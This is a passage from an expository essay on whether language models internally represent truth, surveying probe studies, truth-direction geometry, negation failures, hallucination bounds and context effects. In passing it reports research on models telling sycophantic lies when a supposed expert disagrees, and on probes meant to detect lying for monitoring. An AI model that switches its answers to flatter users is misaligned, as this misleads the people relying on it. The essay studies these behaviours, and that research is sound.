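Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor either because people seldom describe their movements in writing or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Only the second explanation would imply a limit of text itself. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already encodes. The answer affects how clearly the contributions of language and sensory experience can be separated.

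A later experiment suggests that the models may have learned more than their answers show. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings. They compared how the model and people arranged test words by their sensory and motor features. The correlation between the two rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577, even though the test words were English. The ratings may have supplied information that the model lacked, or taught it to express what it already had. The transfer between languages fits the second explanation better, but doesn't prove it.

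The differences may go beyond the senses and the body. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) argues that language models also anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people. But none of these comparisons tests whether a model's words refer to things in the world. Someone born without a sense of smell knows less about roses than other people do, but can still refer to them.

### Why a map is not yet a judgement

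Representing where places are is different from representing whether a sentence about them is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" mention the same two places, so a probe that reads off locations could give much the same answer for both, and the locations alone don't separate the true sentence from the false one. The difference is clearer in word2vec, whose vectors can put the months in a circle. It has vectors only for words, so it has no state that could count as accepting or rejecting "May comes after June".

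A researcher can compare the decoded position of Paris with the borders of France and conclude that the sentence "Paris is in France" is true, but then the researcher, rather than the model, has made the judgement. Barenholtz notes that decoding a property from a model is not in itself evidence that the model uses it. Sometimes there is separate evidence of use. For example, Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models use circular representations of the months to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

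Even then, the model has used its calendar to predict a word. If a child in a story gets the answer wrong, the model could use the same calendar to predict that wrong answer, and the prediction would be good. A representation of truth would have to distinguish the correct answer from the child's, whichever one the text is about to state. It would also have to work for claims about other subjects, such as chemistry or history.

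## Why predicting text can produce a representation of truth

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Even so, linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in the activations of many language models, and the separation comes from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a copy with random weights. On statements about animals, probes on the random copy had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, close to chance, while probes on the trained model reached 1.0.

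*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the rest of a passage better if it works out whether the statements in it tend to be true or false. Truth would then be like the state of the board in Othello, which the training text never shows but which helps to predict the next move.

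To check the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Of about 71,000 events with a definite label, 2.09% were marked false. If false events were scattered at random, both events would be false in 0.044% of pairs. Among pairs from the same document, both were false in 0.09%, about twice that rate.

These labels don't pick out false statements. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that annotators judged each event from the text alone. In "The navy did not attack the port", the attack counts as a false event even though the sentence may be true. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of which are on military conflicts. So the check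 shows that mentions of things that didn't happen cluster together. False claims very plausibly cluster too, since conspiracy forums surely contain more of them than encyclopedias do, but the check is weak evidence for that.

### What a guess about truth is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much a model gains by tracking truth in a simple artificial language. Each passage makes two claims, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as *France's capital* with *Paris*, then *Churchill's nationality* with *British*. In a share ρ of passages, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are drawn at random from a long list of A attributes.

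Take two ideal models that have both memorized all the correct attributes. One can also tell whether the passage is true, and the other can't, so it always gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remainder over the list. Their penalties for predicting the second attribute, in bits, are:

| | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can tell | 0 | log₂ A |
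| Model that can't tell | −log₂ ρ | log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) |

Both models pay log₂ A on false passages, because nobody can predict a random draw. The average difference between them is therefore

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. If half of all passages are true, the model that can't distinguish true passages from false ones needs one extra bit for every passage, so tracking truth saves 1 bit per passage. If 99% are true, it needs only 0.01 extra bits for a true passage but 6.6 for a false one, and the average saving is about 0.08 bits. The saving is zero only if all passages are true or all are false.

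A model can identify a false passage from its first claim, but only if it has already memorized the correct attribute. An attribute chosen at random from the list of 512 is correct only once in 512 times, so a wrong first attribute almost always means that the second will be random too.

### From a mismatch to a direction

The next step is to explain how a network turns this clue into something a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues studied a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a single layer. They gave every word its own coordinate so that they could read the learned weights directly. When the network processes a claim, it adds up four terms:

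(subject that the attribute belongs to − subject in the text) + (attribute expected − attribute in the text)

For "France's capital is Paris", this is France − France + Paris − Paris, which is zero. For "France's capital is Rome", it is Italy − France + Paris − Rome, where no terms cancel. The trained weights aren't exactly equal, so the cancellation is usually partial, but a true claim always leaves a shorter vector than a false one.

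A linear probe can't separate true claims from false ones using only a difference in vector length. Consider two true claims, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, and two false ones, France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Both pairs contain the same four words, and their vectors add up to the same total. A probe takes a weighted sum, so its scores for the two pairs must also have the same total. It therefore can't put both true claims above a threshold and both false ones below it.

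Normalization solves this problem. Transformers routinely rescale their vectors to a standard length, which enlarges short vectors relative to long ones. Suppose all the weights in the small network are 1. Besides the four terms, the vector has two coordinates of size 1, one for the current word and one for its position in the passage. After a true claim the four terms vanish, so the vector's length is √2. After a false claim each term has size ½, because the network averages over two words, so the length is √3. Dividing by the length makes the position coordinate 0.71 for true claims and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can distinguish them using that coordinate alone.

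Normalization also makes the network more confident in predicting the second attribute after a true claim, because it enlarges the part of the vector that points to the correct answer. After a false claim, the leftover *Paris* is as strong a candidate as the correct second attribute, so the network spreads its probability more widely. Adjusting its confidence in this way gives the network the reduction in loss calculated above.

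### Memorizing first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer network on passages of which 99% were true. The network memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 passages each. By then it gave the correct second attribute a probability of nearly 1 even in false passages. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around batch 7,500, after about a million passages, and the network's probability for the correct attribute in false passages fell at about the same time. The direction took longer to appear when a larger share of the passages were true. It still appeared at 99.9% but not at 100%, where tracking truth doesn't improve the network's predictions.

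Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. But the researchers deliberately paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment shows what happens if the hypothesis holds, not whether ordinary text pairs sentences this way.

To study a model trained on ordinary text, the researchers used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers had saved copies throughout training. The researchers gave each copy a series of factual statements and tested whether a probe could correctly classify the earlier ones as true or false.

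| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the truth signal grows gradually and begins well before memorization levels off, perhaps because real training keeps introducing new facts. The researchers found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in this model, where it builds up over many layers. The small network shows that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but large models may well develop one in a different way.

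Progress may not be steady either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of OLMo3, a newer open model, saved during training. Their prompts contained obvious truths and falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each labelled correctly. The model then had to judge claims whose truth is surprising, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Its accuracy rose and fell repeatedly as training went on. On a related test, in which the answers to earlier sums ran 1, 2, 3, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within about 40 billion training tokens, a small fraction of the trillions it had processed. Wen and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their activations, so a model could have kept a representation of truth but stopped using it.

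There is some evidence that a large model gives true statements a lower probability after false ones, and that it uses its truth direction when predicting text. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, as the hypothesis predicts, although the model could also have picked up the pattern of wrong answers from the prompt. The researchers then added three times the difference between the average activations for true and false statements to the model's activations. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The result may not extend far beyond one kind of fact, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that steering along a direction common to many domains slightly reduced performance.

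### What counts as true

In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a truth direction can arise "without any built-in semantics". The network compares a claim with what it has memorized, which depends on what people wrote. If most training passages named Sydney as Australia's capital, the network would predict *Sydney* and treat *Canberra* as a sign of an unreliable passage.

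The experiments show that the network tracks what people usually write, but they don't show that it tracks truth. Where most writers are right, what they usually write is also true, which is probably why the direction looks so much like truth when researchers test it on statements about capitals and languages.

Prediction might still favour truth when correct and incorrect statements are equally common, if the correct ones are easier to predict. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small networks on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, the largest of the four networks in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible errors. A network that only matched frequencies would give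 it 50%. The advantage disappeared when the errors followed one consistent false rule. Training seems to favour solutions that fit a pattern, even if the pattern comes from a false rule.

### Recognizing the writer

An earlier explanation, proposed by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, is that truthful sources resemble each other in ways a model can detect, such as a formal style. A model learns to represent this shared character, or persona, because it helps predict what such a source will write next. When a question calls up the truthful persona, the model answers as those sources would.

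They tested this on Alpaca, a small assistant model from 2023, using questions that people often get wrong. A probe on the model's activations for the question, before it had written anything, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of actual positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) Fine-tuning on truthful answers then raised the share of truthful answers to other questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. When human judges rated the answers, the improvement from truthful fine-tuning was smaller, from 32% to 58%.

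The training questions had no factual connection to the test questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, can't teach a model about the climate. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the model adopt the truthful persona in general. They acknowledge that part of the gain may have come from the model learning to answer "no", since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the correct answer.

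They also trained networks on equations with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give either 5 or 1. Every equation began with a label for its author. When some authors were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none, the network generalized an author's truthfulness to operators it had never seen that author use. It showed no such clear pattern when each author was truthful about a different set of operators, even though the training data contained just as many facts. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whoever the author was, so the network apparently computed both and then selected one.

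The author labels gave this network a direct cue to reliability. The passages in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language have no authors or style, so their network can assess a passage only by comparing its claims with what it has memorized. The two methods would give different results for a conspiracy theory written like an encyclopedia entry, since its style suggests a reliable source but its claims don't match what the model has memorized. Real models can presumably use both methods, which makes probes harder to interpret. A probe that separates truthful from untruthful web pages may have found a representation of style.

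### Why good predictors still invent birthdays

Even a model with a good representation of truth can assert falsehoods, and accurate prediction sometimes requires it to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

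Birthdays are a useful example because they can't be worked out from other facts. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of a birthday that appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses it to estimate the chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone the text has not covered. This works because a text that mentions many people only once probably leaves out many others, even though the model may remember the two obscure birthdays perfectly well.

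If a model has never encountered a person, its best prediction of their birthday gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability. This minimizes the prediction penalty and accurately reflects the model's ignorance. But a model that generates text has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If people who write about birthdays nearly always state a date, a model that imitates them will too. About 20% of its birthday claims will then be false, even if every sentence in the training data was true.

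Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on such arbitrary facts satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20%, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so if δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90%, so the formula no longer gives a useful lower bound on the error rate.

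The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and define δ as the difference between their total probability under the model and under the training distribution. Prediction training pushes δ towards zero, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty. A base model should therefore have a small δ, in which case the bound implies that it will make errors.

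Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without prompts or the option of declining to answer. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations and found that, as predicted, false statements became more common roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved their false statements.

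More data helps only if it covers the missing facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a larger training set alone can't eliminate errors as long as the model produces statements outside that set. The framework treats every statement in the source as a fact and assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be facts. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but much less so for geography, where a model can infer that Paris is in Europe from the fact that France is.

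A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but it then no longer imitates the text. For example, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never makes anything up, but it predicts text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Post-training could teach models to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines to answer. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

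A false answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal signal of truth or uncertainty. But to decline when it would be wrong, a model needs a signal that separates its correct answers from its mistakes, and good calibration doesn't guarantee one. A model that gives every answer a 75% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated if a quarter of them are wrong, but those identical scores can't identify the wrong ones. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model was wrong 25% of the time, and reducing its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers.

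## How reliably a probe can separate true statements from false ones

To train a probe, researchers need statements that they already know to be true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Half of them are true. They ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, and recorded its activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. This gives one vector h of 4,096 numbers per sentence at each of the model's 32 layers. The probe subtracts the average vector μ and turns a weighted sum of what remains into a probability:

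P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

Training adjusts the weights w until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. The weights form a vector of 4,096 numbers, so they define a direction in activation space, called the truth direction. A simpler way to find such a direction is to take the average activation for true sentences and subtract the average for false ones.

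A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on only 1,116 sentences, could probably fit even random labels, so only its performance on new sentences counts. Poulis and colleagues held out 478 sentences, and from layer 4 onwards their probes separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly.

The full stop matters because without it the last token is the answer itself, so a probe can pick up differences between words like *France* and *Australia*. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested the effect of the full stop with other factual sentences and six small models. At the embedding layer, before the models had computed anything, the average AUROC was 0.534 without the full stop and 0.5 with it. A score of 0.5 is chance, as expected when every sentence ends in the same token.

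The wording of a statement can also reveal whether it is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the letters and words of several well-known test sets, without using a language model. They classified 46% of the city sentences correctly, which is no better than guessing. But they classified 99% of the statements that one number is larger than another correctly, presumably because such a statement is usually true if it starts with a large number. A high score on number comparisons is therefore poor evidence that a model represents truth.

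### The early claims

In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Collin Burns and colleagues did without labels by looking for a direction in the activations that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1, with neither close to a half. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits them with showing that models represent whether a statement is true even when they generate the wrong answer.

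Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes work across topics. In one experiment, they trained probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes were right 97% of the time for two sizes of Llama 2. Garg's wording classifier scored 49% on the same test, so the probes must have used information that the words alone don't provide.

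Probes were less reliable on negated statements. Those that Marks and Tegmark trained on affirmative sentences about cities correctly classified 75% of the negated ones for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only 37% for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is worse than guessing. In "Still no lie detector for language models", Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers also failed on negated statements. All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, but Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed a simple explanation for the negation failure in 2024 that still applies to newer models.

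### Why "not" can turn a probe upside down

Suppose that two things about a sentence's truth affect the model's activation. One is a general truth component g, which points the same way in every sentence. The other is a flipping component f, which reverses when the sentence contains "not". The activation is then

h = μ + τg + τpf

where τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average for sentences of that type. Among affirmative sentences, true ones differ from false ones by 2(g + f). A probe that uses the difference between averages therefore has weights in the direction g + f. A negated sentence lies at τ(g − f) from its average, so the probe gives it a score of

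τ(g + f)·(g − f) = τ(|g|² − |f|²)

If g is longer than f, true negated sentences still score above false ones. If f is longer, the order reverses, so the AUROC falls towards 0 rather than towards 0.5. For example, take g = (1, 0) and f = (0, 2):

| Sentence | Activation, relative to average | Score from weights (1, 2) | Score from weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
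| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the affirmative sentences has weights (1, 2). It classifies those sentences correctly but misclassifies both negated ones. Training on all four sentences gives weights (1, 0), which classify all four correctly.

The flipping component is positive for both sentences that pair Paris with France, with or without "not". So it may represent only the association between a city and its country, which word2vec can also capture. A probe that depends on it can score perfectly on affirmative sentences without detecting truth.

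Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, fit this pattern well. A truth direction learned from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction that combined both types scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The truth directions for the two types had a cosine of −0.415, which means that f was about 1.6 times as long as g if the two are at right angles.

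Poulis and colleagues show that the balance between the flipping and general components changes across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative city sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the flipping component accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general component for about 10%. They were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied. The general component was larger by layer 16, and in the middle layers the probes also worked on negated sentences. A natural interpretation is that the model first represents whether the city and country go together, and only later combines this with the "not".

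Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger's two-component picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth. A researcher who looks at only one layer can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. At layer 7, for example, a probe scored nearly perfectly on its own test set but systematically classified true negated sentences as false.

### Statements that take some working out

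A model can recall that Paris is in France, but it has to compute whether "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" is true. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became detectable much later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes trained on one-step sums did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. Probes trained on two-step sums still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step sums.

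Counting had a similar effect, even though the facts were no harder. One sentence was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on lists of five cities had an AUROC of about 0.82. Probes trained on lists of two were nearly perfect on such lists but scored only 0.57 on lists of five. The drop appeared at three cities, and adding more made little difference. With two cities, the model may not need to count, because it can check whether both are in the country.

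These results could mean that the model represents truth differently for harder statements, or that it hasn't computed whether the statement is true by the time it processes the full stop. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so the experiment can't rule out the second explanation. A model that writes out its reasoning might represent the answer clearly a few hundred tokens later. The four models they tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

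One of their results is good evidence that some of the representation is shared. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements, including negated ones, even though "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" have hardly anything in common except that both are true.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a broader test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, those trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The fictional statement "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in the sense that Tolkien wrote it, so a direction that separates true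 from false in both fictional and empirical statements can't depend only on whether a statement matches the physical world.

The probes did badly on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the sycophantic cases, the model first answered a science question on its own. It then got the same question from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer, and the researchers counted it as lying if it switched. This label depends on the model's earlier answer, not directly on the truth, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

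The other cases began with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A false statement did what the user asked, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked truth should therefore score near 0, and one that tracked whether a statement did what the user asked should score near 1. These probes scored 0.55, so they seem to have tracked neither consistently.

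A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together performed well on all of them. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But because of the reversed labels, the combined probe had to classify a true statement as honest in one setting and as a lie in the other. Its direction is therefore more likely to track honesty, in the sense of meeting the user's expectations, than truth.

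The angle between two probes' directions was a poor guide to whether a probe would transfer. Some pairs were almost at right angles but worked well on each other's statements. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them, so two probes' weights can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without affecting their scores. A similarity measure that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary more accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

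Post-training may partly explain why probes have trouble with sycophantic lies. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies. In the assistant versions, this fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. The researchers suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophancy away from that of other falsehoods. This effect is not entirely certain, because in two Qwen models the difference appeared only when the researchers restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly.

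To find out whether a model uses such directions, the researchers pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along several of them and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names. Domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average. The general direction narrowed it by 0.07, which makes the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. These changes are small and seldom altered which answer the model ranked higher. The test used only factual questions, while the general direction mixes in sycophancy, which may be why it narrowed the gap. It could still be useful for monitoring a model, even if it doesn't work for steering.

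### When the conversation changes the answer

Most probing experiments present statements on their own. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions were then almost at right angles to the original ones, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the new prompts in some layers. The loss of accuracy shows a real failure to transfer, while the large angle alone is weak evidence because angles predict transfer poorly. Adding only the question had little effect. The directions changed a lot only when "Answer:" followed the statement, perhaps because the model was then preparing a reply.

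Adding relevant information also changes a model's truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without a supporting document in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were roughly at right angles in the early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than documents that agreed with it.

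A conversation can reverse a probe's scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 Google model, using questions with a "Yes" or "No" answer attached, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of wrong answers, the probes scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

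This suggests that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by what was actually true, to the training data. The new probe stayed fairly stable on general science questions. But after a conversation in which the model played a spiritual guide and called itself a god, the probe reversed on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy on those questions also fell, from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

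Replaying a script from another source had a similar effect to a conversation Gemma wrote itself. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to whatever role it is playing, which fits these results better than the idea that its beliefs change every few lines. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so it may be stronger in larger models.

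### Typos, word order and translation

Most of these experiments tested the probe on a kind of text it had not been trained on, so poor results could be due to either the probe or the model. To separate the two, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the statements and trained new probes on the altered text. If the new probes also did badly, the model's representation of truth must itself have become less clear, at least in the activations the probes were given.

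They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. To measure how unusual the text had become, they used perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They then fitted a line showing how quickly AUROC fell as perplexity rose. A slope of 0 means no loss, and a more negative slope means a faster one. These are some of the slopes for their non-linear probe, on simple true-or-false statements and on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark:

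| Model | Simple statements | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | −1.45 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |

The largest model was the least robust, and probe accuracy hardly declined on the Gemma models. But accuracy can also hold steady because it was low to begin with. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of sizes because its AUROC on the original statements was only 0.59. Their linear probe had slopes of exactly 0.00 in seven of eight tests on Gemma models, as one would expect if it had never worked there. I would not take the Gemma results as evidence of robustness without seeing the underlying scores.

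Translating the statements into French and Spanish reduced the probes' performance more than expected from perplexity, which was not noticeably higher for the translated text. Negation did not reduce performance once the probes had trained on negated sentences. This supports the explanation above that the failure comes from the choice of training sentences and not from the model.

More training text on a topic did not seem to make its representation more robust. Haller and colleagues used low perplexity as a sign that a topic was well covered in training. Questions on US history had an average perplexity of 6.3 and a steep slope of −1.80, while those on electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. However, the history questions were more than ten times as long, which may have lowered their perplexity by giving the model more context for predicting each token.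 The engineering probe also started from an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.81 for history. The comparison shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee robustness, but it is weaker evidence about how much training text on a topic helps.

Another weakness of the study is that Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best for each model on the original text, then used the same layer for the altered text. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelled or rearranged sentence, its representation of truth might appear a few layers after the one they tested. Some of the loss may also come from the model misreading the sentence, since a typo can turn one name into another.

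More natural changes of style may harm probes less. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that changing the register of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact, although negation and switching to a different set of questions still caused failures.

### No general direction, or one that is hard to isolate

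Sceptics take a probe's failure to transfer to new kinds of statements as evidence that models have many separate representations of truth and no general one. Another possible explanation is that a general representation exists, but the probe learns other features that also predict the labels in a narrow set of training examples.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe can fail to detect the truth even when a model's activations encode it. In his game, the prompt tells a model whether a secret value is 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be learning either one. On a version of Gemma 2 that always lied to rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival cases. A probe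 trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have found only a copy of the input, because the prompt states the secret value. The experiment therefore shows that a score near 0 is no evidence that the model lacks a general representation of truth, but it doesn't show that the model had one.

However, a probe trained on many subjects can succeed by combining a separate direction for each, even if the model has no general representation of truth. Imagine a model in which true statements about geography shift the activations by (1, 0), true statements about arithmetic shift them by (0, 1), and false statements shift them the opposite way. The two subjects share no truth direction, yet a probe with weights (1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. *The Truthfulness Spectrum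 Hypothesis* raises the possibility that its own general direction is such a combination.

Only a test on a subject missing from the probe's training data can tell these cases apart. In the imaginary model, a geography probe with weights (1, 0) would give every arithmetic statement a score of 0, whether true or false. Real probes do much better when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, trained on sums and tested on cities, or trained on definitions and tested on empirical facts. In 2024 Junteng Liu and colleagues found that training on more than 40 varied datasets made probes work much better on new tasks. A shared component is therefore the better explanation for short statements in ordinary wording that a model can assess at once. It is much less clear that the same component is present in multi-step sums, in altered text, or after the model has taken on a role.

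Most of this evidence comes from small models or from models released in 2024, partly because probing requires access to activations, which companies don't provide for their leading models. In an encouraging newer result, *Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger's method on Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model from 2025, and the general direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. In 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements. But a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of false statements typically accepted just half of the true ones, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make too many mistakes to be a dependable lie detector.

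Jayabahu's point about labels also applies to the basic experiment with Paris, where the true sentences are the ones people usually write. Even a probe that works on every subject and handles negation perfectly could be detecting what people usually write rather than what is true.

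## What the representation follows when the text is wrong

"Paris is in France" is true, widely believed, probable as text and the answer a language model will give, so a probe that scores it highly could be detecting any of the four. In other cases they come apart:

| Statement | True? | Common belief? | Probable text? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
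| Paris is not in Australia | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sydney is Australia's capital, if most writers said so | no | yes | yes | probably yes |
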